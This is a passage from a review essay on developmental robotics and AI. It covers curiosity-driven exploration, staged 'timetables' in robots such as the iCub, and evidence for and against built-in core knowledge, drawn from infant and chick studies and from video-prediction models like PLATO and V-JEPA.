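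Adults did better than the curious agents on every measure of exploration in the preprint, and the agents needed more than 100 times as many steps to reach a similar level. Rewarding agents for varied states didn't guarantee more variety, as those agents ended up with lower entropy than the other trained agents.

We can learn little from this comparison about what a newborn mind needs. More than 90% of the children had played video games before, and about three-quarters had played Minecraft itself. They already knew that trees provide wood and that skeletons are dangerous, so their advantage over the agents may have come from knowledge as much as from better curiosity. The results for people are also correlational. A player who gets further in the game will see more states and gain more control, whatever motivated the exploration.

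### Can curiosity come first?

Most of these rewards depend on experience that an agent doesn't have at its first moment. Learning progress is the clearest example. Oudeyer and colleagues' program needs about 40 errors to compute the first value, and at least two regions to compare. While all experience belongs to a single region, the program rates every action as equally interesting and the robot moves at random. This is why the Playground robot's first phase, which nobody had to program separately, had no focus.

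Empowerment has the same problem. Lidayan and colleagues' calculation treats the results of untried actions as completely uncertain, so a new agent's empowerment is zero everywhere. Prediction error is available after the agent's first action, since even an untrained network predicts something, but the first errors depend mainly on the network's arbitrary initial settings. Novelty needs only a memory and a way to tell whether two situations are the same. Like the orienting reflex, it is strongest when the agent knows least. But all untried actions are equally novel, so even novelty gives the agent no basis for choosing which one to try first.

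A reward can make an action more or less likely to happen again, but the agent has to act before there is anything to reward. Each of these systems therefore needs another source of first movements, which in practice is more or less random action. Curiosity then directs the agent's actions for as long as the agent learns, so it is a permanent drive rather than a bootstrapping algorithm.

| Part of the starting state | Playground robot | OIST robot | Baby Sophia | Curious agents in Crafter |
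|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Robot dog that can't walk | Two wheels and an arm | Simulated infant | Game character |
| Reflexes and ready-made movements | Turning the head, biting and hitting | None | None | Game actions such as placing a table |
| Drives | Learning progress | Information gain, varied movement and obeying commands | Bonuses for new touches, balance and visible hands | Novelty or varied states |
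| Learning rules | A predictor for each region | A predictive network and reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
| Timetable | None | None | Babbling before watching its hands, fixed poses before random ones, one arm before two | Random actions fall from 100% to 1% over 250,000 steps |
| Knowledge | Detectors for tagged, bitten and swinging objects | A tutor's names for what the robot does | A map of 68 body regions | Labels for everything in view |

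Two items in the timetable row look more like start-up processes. The Crafter agents began by acting entirely at random, and a fixed schedule then reduced the share of random actions almost to zero. Baby Sophia's 10,000 steps of babbling produced a hand detector that the program used from then on. But the Playground robot needed no such schedule. It kept a constant share of random actions throughout, and it began to focus once the program had split its experience into regions with different rates of progress.

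Poli and colleagues make a stronger claim for curiosity in an abstract that Bownds (2026) reposted in *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions*. They tested curiosity in 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months, then built the same mechanisms into neural networks that chose which of 20 tasks to practise. They report that curiosity, together with physical constraints like those of a brain, was sufficient for complex structures and abilities to emerge. But the researchers supplied the 20 tasks, so the networks only had to choose among problems already defined for them.

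Wright (2026), in *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island*, reports on an MIT study in which AI agents, left to themselves, invented games, built temples and drew mandalas. One agent, Eko, spelled out its name in blocks. Eko could already spell, so its play shows what curiosity can do with existing knowledge rather than how an agent gets its first knowledge.

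## Does growth continue after it has started?

A process that starts an agent learning may do nothing to keep it learning, so an engineer has to solve both problems. Curiosity kept the Playground robot busy for most of a day, but once it could look, bite and hit, it had little left to learn on its play mat. Other agents that started well also stopped early. Marques's simulated legs had nothing more to acquire after their reflexes, and Der and Martius's humanoid couldn't build on its movements because it didn't retain them.

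### Six criteria

Ongoing emergence is development in which each new skill becomes the basis of further new skills. Prince, Helder and Hollich (2005), in *Ongoing Emergence*, list six criteria for it:

1. The agent keeps acquiring skills.
2. It incorporates new skills with those it already has.
3. It develops its own values and goals.
4. It bootstraps its first skills.
5. Its skills are stable.
6. The results are reproducible.

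Only the fourth criterion is about whether growth starts. Der and Martius's humanoid arguably meets it, but fails the fifth. The sixth is easy to neglect because runs on real robots are slow. Ramstad's repeated runs of Drescher's program were a rare attempt to check it.

According to Guerin, Prince and colleagues reviewed the robots of their time and found no full evidence that any of them met the second criterion. Some systems developed from one stage to the next and then stopped.

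### What counts as a new stage?

An agent can add skills for a long time without changing in kind. Guerin illustrates the difference with one of Piaget's examples, in which an adult shows an infant how to bring an out-of-reach toy closer by hitting it with a stick. An infant in the fourth sensorimotor substage may copy the hitting but doesn't adjust it, even when a blow happens to move the toy slightly closer. An infant in the fifth substage also hits crudely at first, but notices how the toy moves and adjusts the blows until the toy is within reach.

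Guerin sees two signs of a real transition here. First, the infant uses an old skill in a new way, which changes that skill and produces others. Second, the infant makes this change because earlier learning has enabled it to notice something in the world. The toy's small movements were there for the younger infant too, but that infant couldn't interpret them.

By this test, the Playground robot never made a real transition, although Guerin credits it with combining looking and biting without instruction. It moved on when an activity stopped improving its predictions, not because it noticed something in the world. Its design made noticing difficult, since its sensors gave it the same few signals from its first hour to its last, so mastering an activity added nothing to what it could perceive.

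Chaput's object-collecting robot did better on noticing, because it could find relationships among its schemas only after building them. But it stopped updating each level of schemas before moving to the next, so its old skills couldn't change. Guerin also considers hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a program learns simple skills from rewards and then uses each as a single step in a longer plan. Most of these programs had only two levels, and many relied on levels their designers had chosen in advance. Guerin concluded in 2011 that no developmental system convincingly showed all the hallmarks of a Piagetian transition.

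Guerin also sees a weakness in abstract tests of this kind. A chess program that learned useful positions, found relationships among them and used these to identify more could meet all six of Prince's criteria without learning anything about the physical world. He therefore wants to see the beginnings of common sense as well. Knowing about containers, for example, includes knowing that an object can be partly inside one or too big to fit, and that the contents can leak out. A robot can't learn this in a grid of squares or on a flat floor with identical balls, however good its learning rule is.

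Built-in skills can also limit later growth, even when they make the start easier. Guerin describes a robot by the researcher Stoytchev that learned what it could do to a hockey puck with five differently shaped sticks. It pushed, pulled and swept with each stick and recorded what happened. But its designer had written these movements by hand, so it could never discover uses for the sticks that required other movements. An agent that has learned a movement through exploration can explore again and adjust it.

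Later work mostly uses the term "open-ended learning", which *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) connects to ongoing emergence. It cites the view that only intrinsic motivation could produce machines that learn this way. Intrinsic motivation may be necessary, but the Playground robot had it and still ran out of things to learn. Nine years after Guerin's survey, *REAL-X* (2020) reported that no system was yet capable of truly open-ended learning.

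### Lifting restrictions one at a time

One remedy is to build a timetable into the starting state. In *Developmental Learning for Autonomous Robots*, Lee, Meng and Chao (2007) start a robot with restricted senses and lift each restriction when learning levels off.

Their robot arm has two joints and moves just above a table. A sensor in its fingertip detects objects underneath. The program covers the space of possible arm positions with overlapping circular patches, called fields, and fills in a field when the arm first reaches it. The program attends to new sensations, and does so less as they repeat.

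Lee and colleagues accept that this system needs something to start it, because with no stimulus and no experience it has no reason to act. They give it a "basic reflex" that runs the motors at full power and sweeps the hand from its resting place to roughly where a mouth would be. This reflex is a very small bootstrapping algorithm. But they name random motor values as the alternative, so the system needs some first movement but doesn't need this particular reflex.

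At first the fingertip sensor was off, and the arm pushed objects away without detecting them. It moved back and forth between its resting place and the body, then explored the edges of its range. By trial 100 it had filled in 54 fields on the boundary, about 85% of those possible. The fingertip sensor switched on once the number of filled fields levelled off. The arm now stopped when it detected an object, touched it repeatedly, and eventually moved from one object to another in a rough cycle.

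In the later trials, each burst of growth followed a change that the team made to the table, while the learning rule stayed the same. The program began to fill in fields away from the boundary when the team put two objects on the table at trial 106, and it quickly filled in more when they moved the objects at trial 180. Between trials 300 and 400, it found only a few more boundary fields. Growth started again when the team added two more objects at trial 400.

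The same method can control how finely the robot divides space. Large fields cover the space quickly but make movements inaccurate, while small fields make movements accurate but take much longer to explore. Lee and colleagues got the best results by starting with the largest fields and switching to smaller ones once the program had visited them all. In one run, the switches came at trials 34 and 68.

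Guerin considers this an excellent way to help a system through its early stages, but points out that the designers engineer the transitions. The robot enters a new stage because an internal total stops rising, which fails the second part of his test. The timetable also ends once the robot has full use of its senses and joints, and something else then has to keep it developing.

### From babbling to stacking objects

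The group later tried a much longer sequence on the iCub, a humanoid robot about the size of a small child (Law, Shaw and colleagues, 2014, *A psychology based approach for longitudinal development in cognitive robotics*). They used 15 of the robot's 53 independent movements, enough to coordinate its eyes, head, torso and arms. They modelled the sequence on the first months of infancy, when control spreads from the eyes and head down the body.

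The eyes could move from the start. The program freed the head when eye control reached a set level, and the arms and torso when the eyes and head together could look at things reliably. It never let the arms and torso learn at the same time, because it couldn't have determined which movement caused which effect. Events in the surroundings determined which learned first.

| Minutes from the start | New behaviour on the physical robot |
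|---|---|
| 0 | Moves its eyes to look at things |
| 20 | Moves its head as well |
| 60 | Reaches smoothly towards things it sees |
| 120 | Turns at the waist to bring things within reach |
| 140 | Touches objects repeatedly |
| 160 | Points to objects out of reach |
| 170 | Grasps objects and moves them around |
| 210 | Places one object on top of another |

The experiment ended after 230 minutes. The robot did its early reaching in a simulator to avoid damage, and the simulator ran at the robot's normal speed. The robot spent ten minutes moving its arms inside a simulated womb, then swiped at objects, and after 20 minutes began to reach some of them. By the end it could place its hand to within a centimetre, which was accurate enough to grasp objects 6 to 8 centimetres wide.

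Law and colleagues also tested what the stages contributed by comparing reaches to 24 targets after equal learning time. A robot that had practised in the simulated womb moved its hand an average of 7.5% further than the straight-line distance, compared with 49.5% for a robot without that practice. The early movements had taken the hand to the edges of its range, which gave the robot a wide spread of positions from which to study its hand later.

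Stages also kept the number of schemas manageable. The program could generalise, for example from touching a green object at one place to touching any coloured object anywhere. Even so, a simulated robot produced 19,244 schemas without stages and 227 with them.

The timetable had less effect on the order of learning. When the team let the head move from the first minute, the robot still didn't learn correct head movements until the eyes had made some progress. The task itself set the order, as it did for much of Pierce and Kuipers's program. Holding the head still at first wasn't essential, but it saved time, since the robot learned the most in an hour when its head was freed after 10 to 20 minutes.

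The timetable also could not make up for a lack of variety in the surroundings. When the robot had only one stationary target to look at, its learning of eye movements stalled once the movements it knew covered about half of its visual field. Coverage rose to about 80% after the team let the head move, because head movements made the same target appear in new places in the visual field.

The best evidence of continued growth comes from the last part of the experiment, when the robot already had its basic movements. After 18 seconds with a green object, the robot had a schema for touching it. By 1 minute 56 seconds, it had learned to grasp the object. By 2 minutes 19 seconds, it had learned to carry the object by reaching to another place while holding it. Later it tried pressing while holding the object, which might have led to tool use, but nothing in the world changed and the program stored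 no schema.

Carrying is a new use of an old skill, so it partly meets Guerin's test. But the reaching movement stayed the same, and the robot didn't adjust it in response to what the object did. This is closer to the fourth substage, in which infants combine actions they have mastered, than to the experiments of the fifth. The robot also had some abilities from the start, although Law and colleagues say it had none. They had programmed the grasp and the button press in advance, and its vision system already picked out objects and their colours and positions.

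### Senses that mature

Human vision develops on a timetable that begins with blurred sight in early infancy, and there is some evidence that missing this stage does harm. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues studied children who were born blind and gained sight later, and so missed the early blur. Many of their visual abilities were intact, but they had particular trouble with generalising and with combining information across a wide area. The children had also spent years without sight, so the missing blur may not be the only cause. In neural network simulations, researchers can change the input alone, and Vogelsang and colleagues report that such simulations support their explanation that missing the blur contributed to these difficulties.

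In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) train networks on videos that change from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp. They argue that this timetable makes vision more robust. The networks would also learn from sharp colour images from the start, so this is evidence that the timetable is useful rather than necessary.

In *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026), the network grows. Each simulated agent has a developmental age, which determines which of its neurons exist. Sensory neurons appear first at the centre of each retina and later towards the sides. Growth depends on age, whereas in Lee's robots it depended on reaching a certain level of learning. The aim is to keep behaviour stable while the network changes, which corresponds to Prince's fifth criterion. An agent can lose old abilities if new neurons disturb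 connections that already worked.

None of these timetables is a bootstrapping algorithm. They limit or redirect learning that some other process has started.

### One robot design in three surroundings

If Lee's arm depended on people to rearrange its table, identical robots should develop differently in different places. Lones, Lewis and Cañamero (2016) tested this in *From Sensorimotor Experiences to Cognitive Development* with a wheeled robot that had to maintain its energy, health and temperature. Simulated hormones signalled what the robot lacked and raised or lowered its tendency to explore. Its network added nodes when the robot met new stimuli, and learned which stimuli had improved or worsened the robot's condition.

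The robot ran for an hour in each of three environments, starting from scratch each time. For the first ten minutes, a caregiver brought it what it needed. It then spent 50 minutes in an ordinary laboratory, in the same laboratory with towers of tin cans and two small moving robots added, or in a cardboard box with its supplies in front of it.

In the ordinary laboratory, the robot at first rushed to replenish anything that fell below about 90%. It gradually came to tolerate levels around 60%, which gave it time to explore. It pushed light plastic balls around and learned to look for supplies near landmarks such as a blue screen.

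The robot among the cans developed the most surprising behaviour. Whenever it knocked over a tower and moved away, the caregiver came in to rebuild it. After 54 minutes the robot began to push a tower over gently, back off and wait, then approach the caregiver. It repeated this sequence eleven times in the remaining six minutes. The robot mostly stayed still in the box.

Lones and colleagues then gave all three robots the same tests, with ten trials of each. The averages in the last two rows come from their individual timings.

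| Test | Laboratory with cans | Ordinary laboratory | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a new, faster charger over the familiar one | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Chose a second new charger that resembled the first | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Found supplies after a screen of cans hid them | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Attention to a ball that seemed to shrink on approach | 50.0 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 18.6 seconds |
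| Attention to an ordinary ball | 16.5 seconds | 15.9 seconds | 18.7 seconds |

There was only one run in each place, so the ten trials are repeated measurements of one robot. Chance events in a single hour could explain some of the difference between the two laboratory robots. The hidden-supplies test also favoured the robot that had lived with the cans. It had spent much of its hour learning to approach and push cans, and may have driven towards them for their own sake. However, the part of its network associated with the supplies stayed active in all ten trials, even when the robot drove past the supplies. The robot from the box had hardly practised driving, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could remember a hidden object.

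The contrast between the box and the laboratories is more convincing. All three robots had the same starting state and the same first ten minutes, and all of them started learning. Learning then almost stopped in the box, where the robot had nothing to explore, although it had everything it needed. A starting state can therefore be sufficient for continued growth only in particular surroundings, and a description of a successful agent is incomplete without them.

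The surroundings usually include people. Lee's team moved the objects, and Lones's caregiver fed the robots and rebuilt the towers. Human infants get far more help than this, and simulators are beginning to simulate that help. *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver* (2026) adds a caregiver to MIMo, the simulated baby in BabyBench, to generate what an infant would see and feel during social interaction.

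| Part of the starting state | Lee's arm | Law's iCub | Lones's robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Arm with two joints and a fingertip sensor | Upper body of a humanoid | Wheels, camera, microphone and infrared sensors |
| Reflexes and ready-made movements | A sweep at full power | Closing the hand on touch, and pressing buttons | Turning towards or away from a stimulus according to its learned value |
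| Drives | Novelty | Novelty | Energy, health, temperature and curiosity |
| Learning rules | Linking arm positions to motor commands | Linking senses to movements, and building schemas | Adding nodes and adjusting their connections |
| Timetable | Touch off at first, and large fields before small ones | Eyes, then head, then arms and torso | None |
| Knowledge | None listed | Detection of coloured objects | Detectors for shapes, colours and sizes |

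### Past the age of two?

Stefik and Price (2023), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, claim that developmental systems stop short of the abilities of a two-year-old. Piaget's sensorimotor stage also ends at about age two. The robots above fit the claim, and their abilities fall well below that level. Law's iCub followed a plan based on the first five or six months of life. Lones and colleagues compare their robot's tower-pushing to the tertiary circular reactions of a child over one, but the robot could act only with its wheels.

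A machine can be ahead of a two-year-old in one respect and far behind in another, so a single age is a rough measure of its development. Large language models converse far better than a two-year-old, but they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Their ability therefore doesn't refute a claim about agents that start with little and learn by acting.

The 2025 OIST robot is a closer test, since it learned language together with movement and could recombine familiar words, an important part of what children learn at around two. But its vocabulary was small and fixed, so the experiment couldn't show whether the robot would go on to learn new words or goals. Poli and colleagues gave their curious networks a ready-made list of tasks, so their work doesn't answer this question either.

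Showing that a system had passed the barrier would take a longer trial and more kinds of measurement. *Physical AI* recommends measuring the variety of an agent's skills, how well it retains them, whether it combines them, how it adapts when its body changes, how safely it acts, and how much work its tutors do. The tutors' work is especially relevant here because a robot that stops developing whenever people stop rearranging its world still depends partly on them for its growth.

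## How much knowledge of the world must be there at the start?

A robot that already knew something about objects and people would need less practice and less help from tutors who rearrange the objects on its table. Many psychologists now think, contrary to Piaget, that newborns have such knowledge, and some AI researchers want to give machines the same advantage. Others doubt that engineers can write down the right knowledge, or that a machine could correct their mistakes.

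### What a baby's gaze reveals

The core knowledge hypothesis, which the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke did most to develop, holds that infants are born with basic concepts of objects, agents, number and space. On this view, they expect from the start that things continue to exist when out of sight, move along continuous paths and don't pass through one another. Piaget had concluded that infants younger than eight or nine months don't expect hidden things to continue to exist, because they don't search for a toy that someone has covered. But searching also takes memory and coordinated reaching, so Spelke and others used a test that requires only looking.

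A violation-of-expectation experiment shows an infant two matched events, one possible and one impossible, and measures how long the infant looks at each. *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) describes one with two pillars. In the possible event, an object passes behind the first pillar, crosses the gap and passes behind the second. In the impossible event, it disappears behind the first pillar and comes out from behind the second without crossing the gap. Infants aged two and a half months look longer at the impossible event. In the best-known experiment of this kind (Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman, 1985), a screen swung back like a drawbridge towards a box. Five-month-olds looked longer when the screen swung all the way, through the space where the box should have been, than when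 it stopped at the box.

Infants may look longer at an event for reasons other than surprise. A screen that swings all the way moves further than one that stops partway, and movement alone may hold a baby's gaze. Experimenters try to rule this out by repeating an event until the infant loses interest, but an infant who hasn't fully lost interest may still prefer the familiar event. Total looking time is also a crude measure. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) cites Yeung, Denison and Johnson's finding that infants' gaze at particular parts of a scene can reveal a sensitivity that total looking time misses.

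Even if the infants really are surprised, their knowledge isn't necessarily innate. An infant who is awake for eight hours a day has had about 600 hours of experience by the age of two and a half months. That might be enough to learn how objects behave.

### Chicks raised in an impossible world

Newborn chicks allow a stricter test because they can walk and search within days, and researchers can control everything they see from hatching. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one in a chamber whose walls displayed a virtual room.

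In the first experiment, eight chicks spent four days with a single moving object, which they came to treat as a companion. Nothing hid the object during those days. Then two screens appeared, and the object moved behind one of them. During the first minute, every chick spent more time by the correct screen. In a harder version, a screen slid to the middle of the room, covered the object and carried it back to one side. Seven of the eight still chose correctly.

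In the second experiment, four chicks grew up in a world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other. They saw this thousands of times. Four other chicks grew up seeing the object come out from behind the same screen it had gone behind. When the team stopped showing where the object came out, all eight chicks waited by the screen it had gone behind.

A chick that goes to the last place it saw its companion would pass this second test without any expectations about hidden objects. The sliding-screen result in the first experiment is harder to explain this way, because the chicks last saw the object in the middle. So the first experiment is good evidence that chicks can keep track of a hidden object before they have seen one disappear. The claim that thousands of counterexamples can't change this ability has weaker support, because it rests on four chicks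 and the second, easier test.

A skill that is present at hatching doesn't have to come straight from the genes. Wood and colleagues point out that each of the waves that cross the retina before birth or hatching is a connected patch moving along a continuous path, much like an object. A learning rule that strengthens connections between cells that fire in sequence could turn these waves into an expectation about objects. Later experience also affects the skill, since chicks that saw an object make visible jumps developed poorer object permanence, although hidden jumps had no effect.

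### Should engineers build it in?

John McCarthy argued in *The Well-Designed Child* (2008) that a well-designed child would start out adapted to general features of the world that hold for every baby, such as objects that persist while their appearance changes. He also argued that evolution never had to start a mind from sensations alone.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program famous for learning without human knowledge, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that its designers had still built in the rules and a method of searching through possible moves. He wanted researchers to study openly what to build in, and his candidates included representations of objects, causality, and the difference between a kind of thing and an individual of that kind.

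Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Building machines that learn and think like people*, call for "start-up software" made up of intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. Intuitive psychology includes understanding that other people have goals. A child who watches an expert play a new video game can assume that the player is seeking rewards, and so work out which objects are good and which are bad without playing. Lake and colleagues want this software in place before an agent takes on harder tasks, but they don't insist that it is innate. This leaves open whether an agent could start without it.

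On the other side, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton argued in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) that an AI system can maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself. Suppose engineers give a robot the statement "cups hold water" without connecting the words to its camera or hands. When the robot encounters a cracked cup, only the engineers can correct the statement, and each such statement they add gives them more to maintain. If they instead build in a prediction of what the camera will show after the robot pours, the robot can detect the error itself.

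Sutton's principle therefore restricts the form of built-in knowledge more than its amount. An expectation that hidden objects reappear where they vanished satisfies the principle easily, since any agent that can see can check it. But the agent also needs a learning rule that uses the result of the check. If Wood and colleagues are right, their chicks kept a wrong expectation despite thousands of chances to correct it.

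### Born competent or born helpless

Animals differ greatly in how much they can do at birth, and the philosopher Aaron Sloman and the biologist Jackie Chappell think robots should too. *The Altricial-Precocial Spectrum for Robots* (2005), their paper, contrasts precocial species, whose young are competent almost at once, with altricial species, whose young are helpless. A newborn deer can find a nipple and run with the herd within hours. Humans, hunting mammals and nest-building birds start out helpless, but some of them develop far more impressive minds.

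A skill tends to be innate when an animal has no chance to learn it, no time, or no room for mistakes. Young blackcaps migrate alone the first time, wildebeest calves must keep up with the herd, and a salmon may not survive its first failure to recognise a predator. Learning is useful when the surroundings vary too much for evolution to prepare an animal for them, as when it hunts unpredictable prey. By the same reasoning, a flight controller should start out competent, while a robot that cares for elderly people needs to learn, though one machine can combine both kinds of skill.

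Sloman and Chappell's more original proposal is that the helpless species start with more than a general learning rule, because evolution has given them abstract knowledge of how possible environments can differ. These animals explore without needing a reward, store useful pieces of perception and action, and combine them. For example, picking something up and moving a hand to the mouth become a single action of bringing an object to the mouth. Sloman and Chappell call these mechanisms "bootstrapping", but the mechanisms keep working and can grow during development instead of stopping after start-up.

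Sloman and Chappell also reject the requirement that an agent get all its meanings from experience. A newborn deer's perception, for example, is about nipples and herds before it has encountered either. They argue that the structure of a set of symbols already limits what it could describe, as a set of axioms limits what can satisfy it, and that links to perception and action narrow the possibilities further. Built-in knowledge could then have meaning, contrary to Taddeo and Floridi's condition. Sloman and Chappell admit that they say very little about how the mechanisms work, so their proposal gives engineers a direction for research but not a design.

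### Hands and eyes from one kind of event

In *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (2012), Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman of the Weizmann Institute built something of the kind Sloman and Chappell had in mind. It dealt with two concepts, hands and the direction of gaze. Infants learn both early, although hands constantly change shape and the visual signs of gaze are slight.

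Their program learns from unlabeled natural videos and has a built-in detector for what they call "mover" events. In a mover event, a moving patch of the image touches a still patch, which then moves or changes. When a hand picks up a cup, the program takes the moving patch as an example of a hand. From many such examples it learns to find hands by their appearance and surroundings, even in still pictures. According to an abstract for a talk at the Technion, the program learned more effectively from mover events than from alternative cues.

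Some of the comparison videos were filmed as if by a baby watching its own hands, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Seeing Like a Baby*. In slides for CBMM, a research centre at MIT, Ullman concludes that an infant's own hands are a separate learned class and not the basis for recognising hands in general, even though they seem a natural place to start. Piaget's infants pay close attention to their own hands.

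The program then uses mover events to learn about gaze. In the Weizmann Institute's *From Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts*, the program stores an image of the person's face at the start of each event and the direction from the face to the point of contact. This works because people usually look at what they are about to handle. The team tested the program on 700 images of eight people, always leaving the person in the test images out of the training, and it estimated gaze direction almost as accurately as adults did.

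The program had a built-in face detector as well as its mover detector. A rolling ball that knocks over a skittle also counts as a mover, so the method depends on hands being the most common movers. Even so, it saves a lot of work, because nobody has to label any hands. The mover detector supplies the first examples of hands, and the program can later recognise hands that move nothing. The detector therefore acts as a bootstrapping algorithm for one concept, but it doesn't start learning in general.

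Infants may need even less built-in knowledge to learn to follow gaze. A robot that learned to do so by a simple mechanism led to the prediction that infants' accuracy would differ between horizontal and vertical directions. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* tested this prediction, and the results supported it. Theories that credit infants with an understanding of shared attention don't predict this difference.

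Having some concepts early can reduce how much experience an agent needs, whether those concepts are innate or learned. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) compared two models. One learned the concept "animate" first and then used it to predict what would happen in a scene, while the other learned the concept and the prediction task together. The first model was more accurate and needed less data.

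### Physics with ready-made objects

Piloto and colleagues, at DeepMind, tested whether a program learns physics better if it starts with objects. Their program, PLATO, receives each frame of a video with every object outlined and a label that identifies the same object from frame to frame. It converts each object into a list of 16 numbers, then learns to predict all the lists for the next frame from those for earlier frames.

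The team trained PLATO on 300,000 short simulated videos of objects rolling, falling and colliding. They then tested it on five concepts, using 5,000 sets of two possible and two impossible videos for each. They made the impossible videos by splicing together parts of the possible ones, so that no single frame or pair of neighbouring frames could show which videos were impossible. "Surprise" here is the program's total prediction error. PLATO gets a set right if its error is larger for the impossible videos, and guessing would give 50%.

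For comparison, the team built a "flat" program that represents the whole scene as one list of 128 numbers, the same total that PLATO uses for its eight objects.

| Concept | With objects (PLATO) | Without objects |
|---|---|---|
| Objects move along continuous paths | 89% | 71% |
| Moving objects keep their direction unless something deflects them | 73% | 69% |
| Objects don't vanish | 68% | 51% |
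| Objects don't pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
| Objects don't change their shape or other features | 66% | 49% |

The flat program's 69% varied so much between runs that it wasn't reliably better than guessing. PLATO still did well when its prediction stage learned from only 50,000 videos, about 28 hours of viewing. It failed completely when that stage wasn't trained, so the outlines didn't contain the answers.

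PLATO's advantage depends partly on how unfamiliar the tests are. In preliminary work, Piloto and colleagues trained both kinds of program on events much closer to the tests, and the gap shrank considerably. An inductive bias should behave this way, since it matters most where relevant experience is lacking. But the outlines and labels give PLATO a lot of help, because a real infant or robot has to find out where one object ends and the next begins.

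### Physics from prediction alone

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested Meta's V-JEPA, a network that has no built-in concept of objects and learns from ordinary videos with parts masked out. An encoder turns the video into lists of numbers, and a predictor fills in the lists for the masked parts. Because the network predicts these lists rather than exact pixel colours, it can leave out unpredictable details, such as the flicker of leaves.

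V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple animated scenes, and in 66% and 62% on two other benchmarks. Untrained networks scored close to 50% on IntPhys. A network that predicted pixels did little better, and so did two multimodal language models from 2024. Those language models are too old to show how well current ones would do.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a general learning principle is enough, without built-in core knowledge. Their most striking evidence is a version of their model trained on only 128 hours of unique video, which still scored over 70% on every IntPhys property. But they trained every version for the equivalent of 30 years of viewing, so this one went through the same 128 hours about 2,000 times, whereas an infant sees most things once.

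V-JEPA also learned much more about single objects than about contact between them. For solidity and collisions, it did no better than untrained networks. PLATO scored 72% on solidity. Although the tests differ, this suggests that being given ready-made objects helps most with learning how things interact. V-JEPA can't handle objects, and Garrido and colleagues suggest that an agent might need to do so to learn about these interactions.

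A harder test weakened the conclusion. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) reports results on IntPhys 2, which has natural shadows and moving cameras. People score 96% on it. The 128-hour network scored 54%, and a later V-JEPA trained on more than a million hours of video scored 52%. Su and colleagues also trained a V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by three young children, and it scored 50%, which is chance level.

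Xu and Cai then tested whether the prediction errors occur at the physical violations. They marked the time and place of each violation and subtracted the error for the possible video from the error for the impossible one, first over the whole picture and then only at the marked place. In one pair from PLATO's test videos, the difference was +0.069 at the violation but −0.017 over the whole picture, so a correct response would have been counted as wrong under the usual whole-picture method. In another pair, the whole-picture result was right only because of errors elsewhere in the picture. For one partly trained network, the two methods led to different conclusions on 43 of 150 pairs.

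The correction lowered some scores sharply. Su and colleagues' network had scored about 80% on PLATO's tests of the rule that objects move along continuous paths, but it scored 54% at the violations themselves. Xu and Cai also trained their own network on video from infants and young children, and it scored near 50% on the same tests. In some scenes, networks made larger errors on the possible event, perhaps because more was moving in it, which raises a doubt like the one about the drawbridge.

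### One child's view

The case for learning is stronger for visual abilities that don't require an understanding of physics. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2024), Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks on about 200 hours of head-camera video from a single child. On average, the best networks reached about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Without labels during this training, they learned broad categories and could roughly locate objects. These results help show how much of vision an agent can learn without the start-up software that Lake had called for in 2017.

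Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, got further by changing what the network has to predict. Their network receives all of one frame and only a tenth of another from less than half a second later, and it predicts the rest of the second frame. Because the first frame contains enough information about how things look, the few visible patches of the second mainly show how things have moved.

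The team can then probe the trained network by changing those patches. To find an object, they shift one small patch of it and have the network predict the rest of the scene. Whatever moves with the patch belongs to the same object. To judge which of two points is further away, they compare the views from two cameras.

The researchers trained one network on 868 hours of video from 34 children and another on 132 hours from one child, or about 13 days of waking life. The two performed similarly on most tasks. The 34-child network judged relative depth correctly more than 90% of the time. It also predicted what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or separates things, with close to 100% accuracy in most categories. A V-JEPA trained on the same 868 hours did clearly worse on the hand test. Performance fell substantially when the researchers hid equal parts of both frames instead. The single-child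 network did about as well when it went through the video only once, in roughly the order the child had experienced it, so it didn't need V-JEPA's 2,000 repetitions.

The hand test is lenient, since a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than the unchanged first frame is. The test also leaves out hidden objects, because a network that takes in only two frames can't retain information for long.

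Aw and colleagues call their position "architectural nativism". They treat the network's design, its learning rule and the procedures for questioning it as innate, and everything else as learned. The innate part could be small enough to fit in a genome, whose limited capacity the neuroscientist Anthony Zador has emphasised. But the procedures contain more knowledge of the world than the word "architectural" implies. The researchers wrote the rule that parts which move together form one object, and this rule is very close to a principle of core knowledge. The network learned which parts move together.

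Another problem with all the head-camera studies is that the children were at least five months old when recording began, and nine months for the 132 hours of video. By then they could already steady their heads, follow moving things and look at whatever interested them. A network trained on such video therefore benefits from a viewpoint that the child has already learned to control.

### Raising networks like chicks

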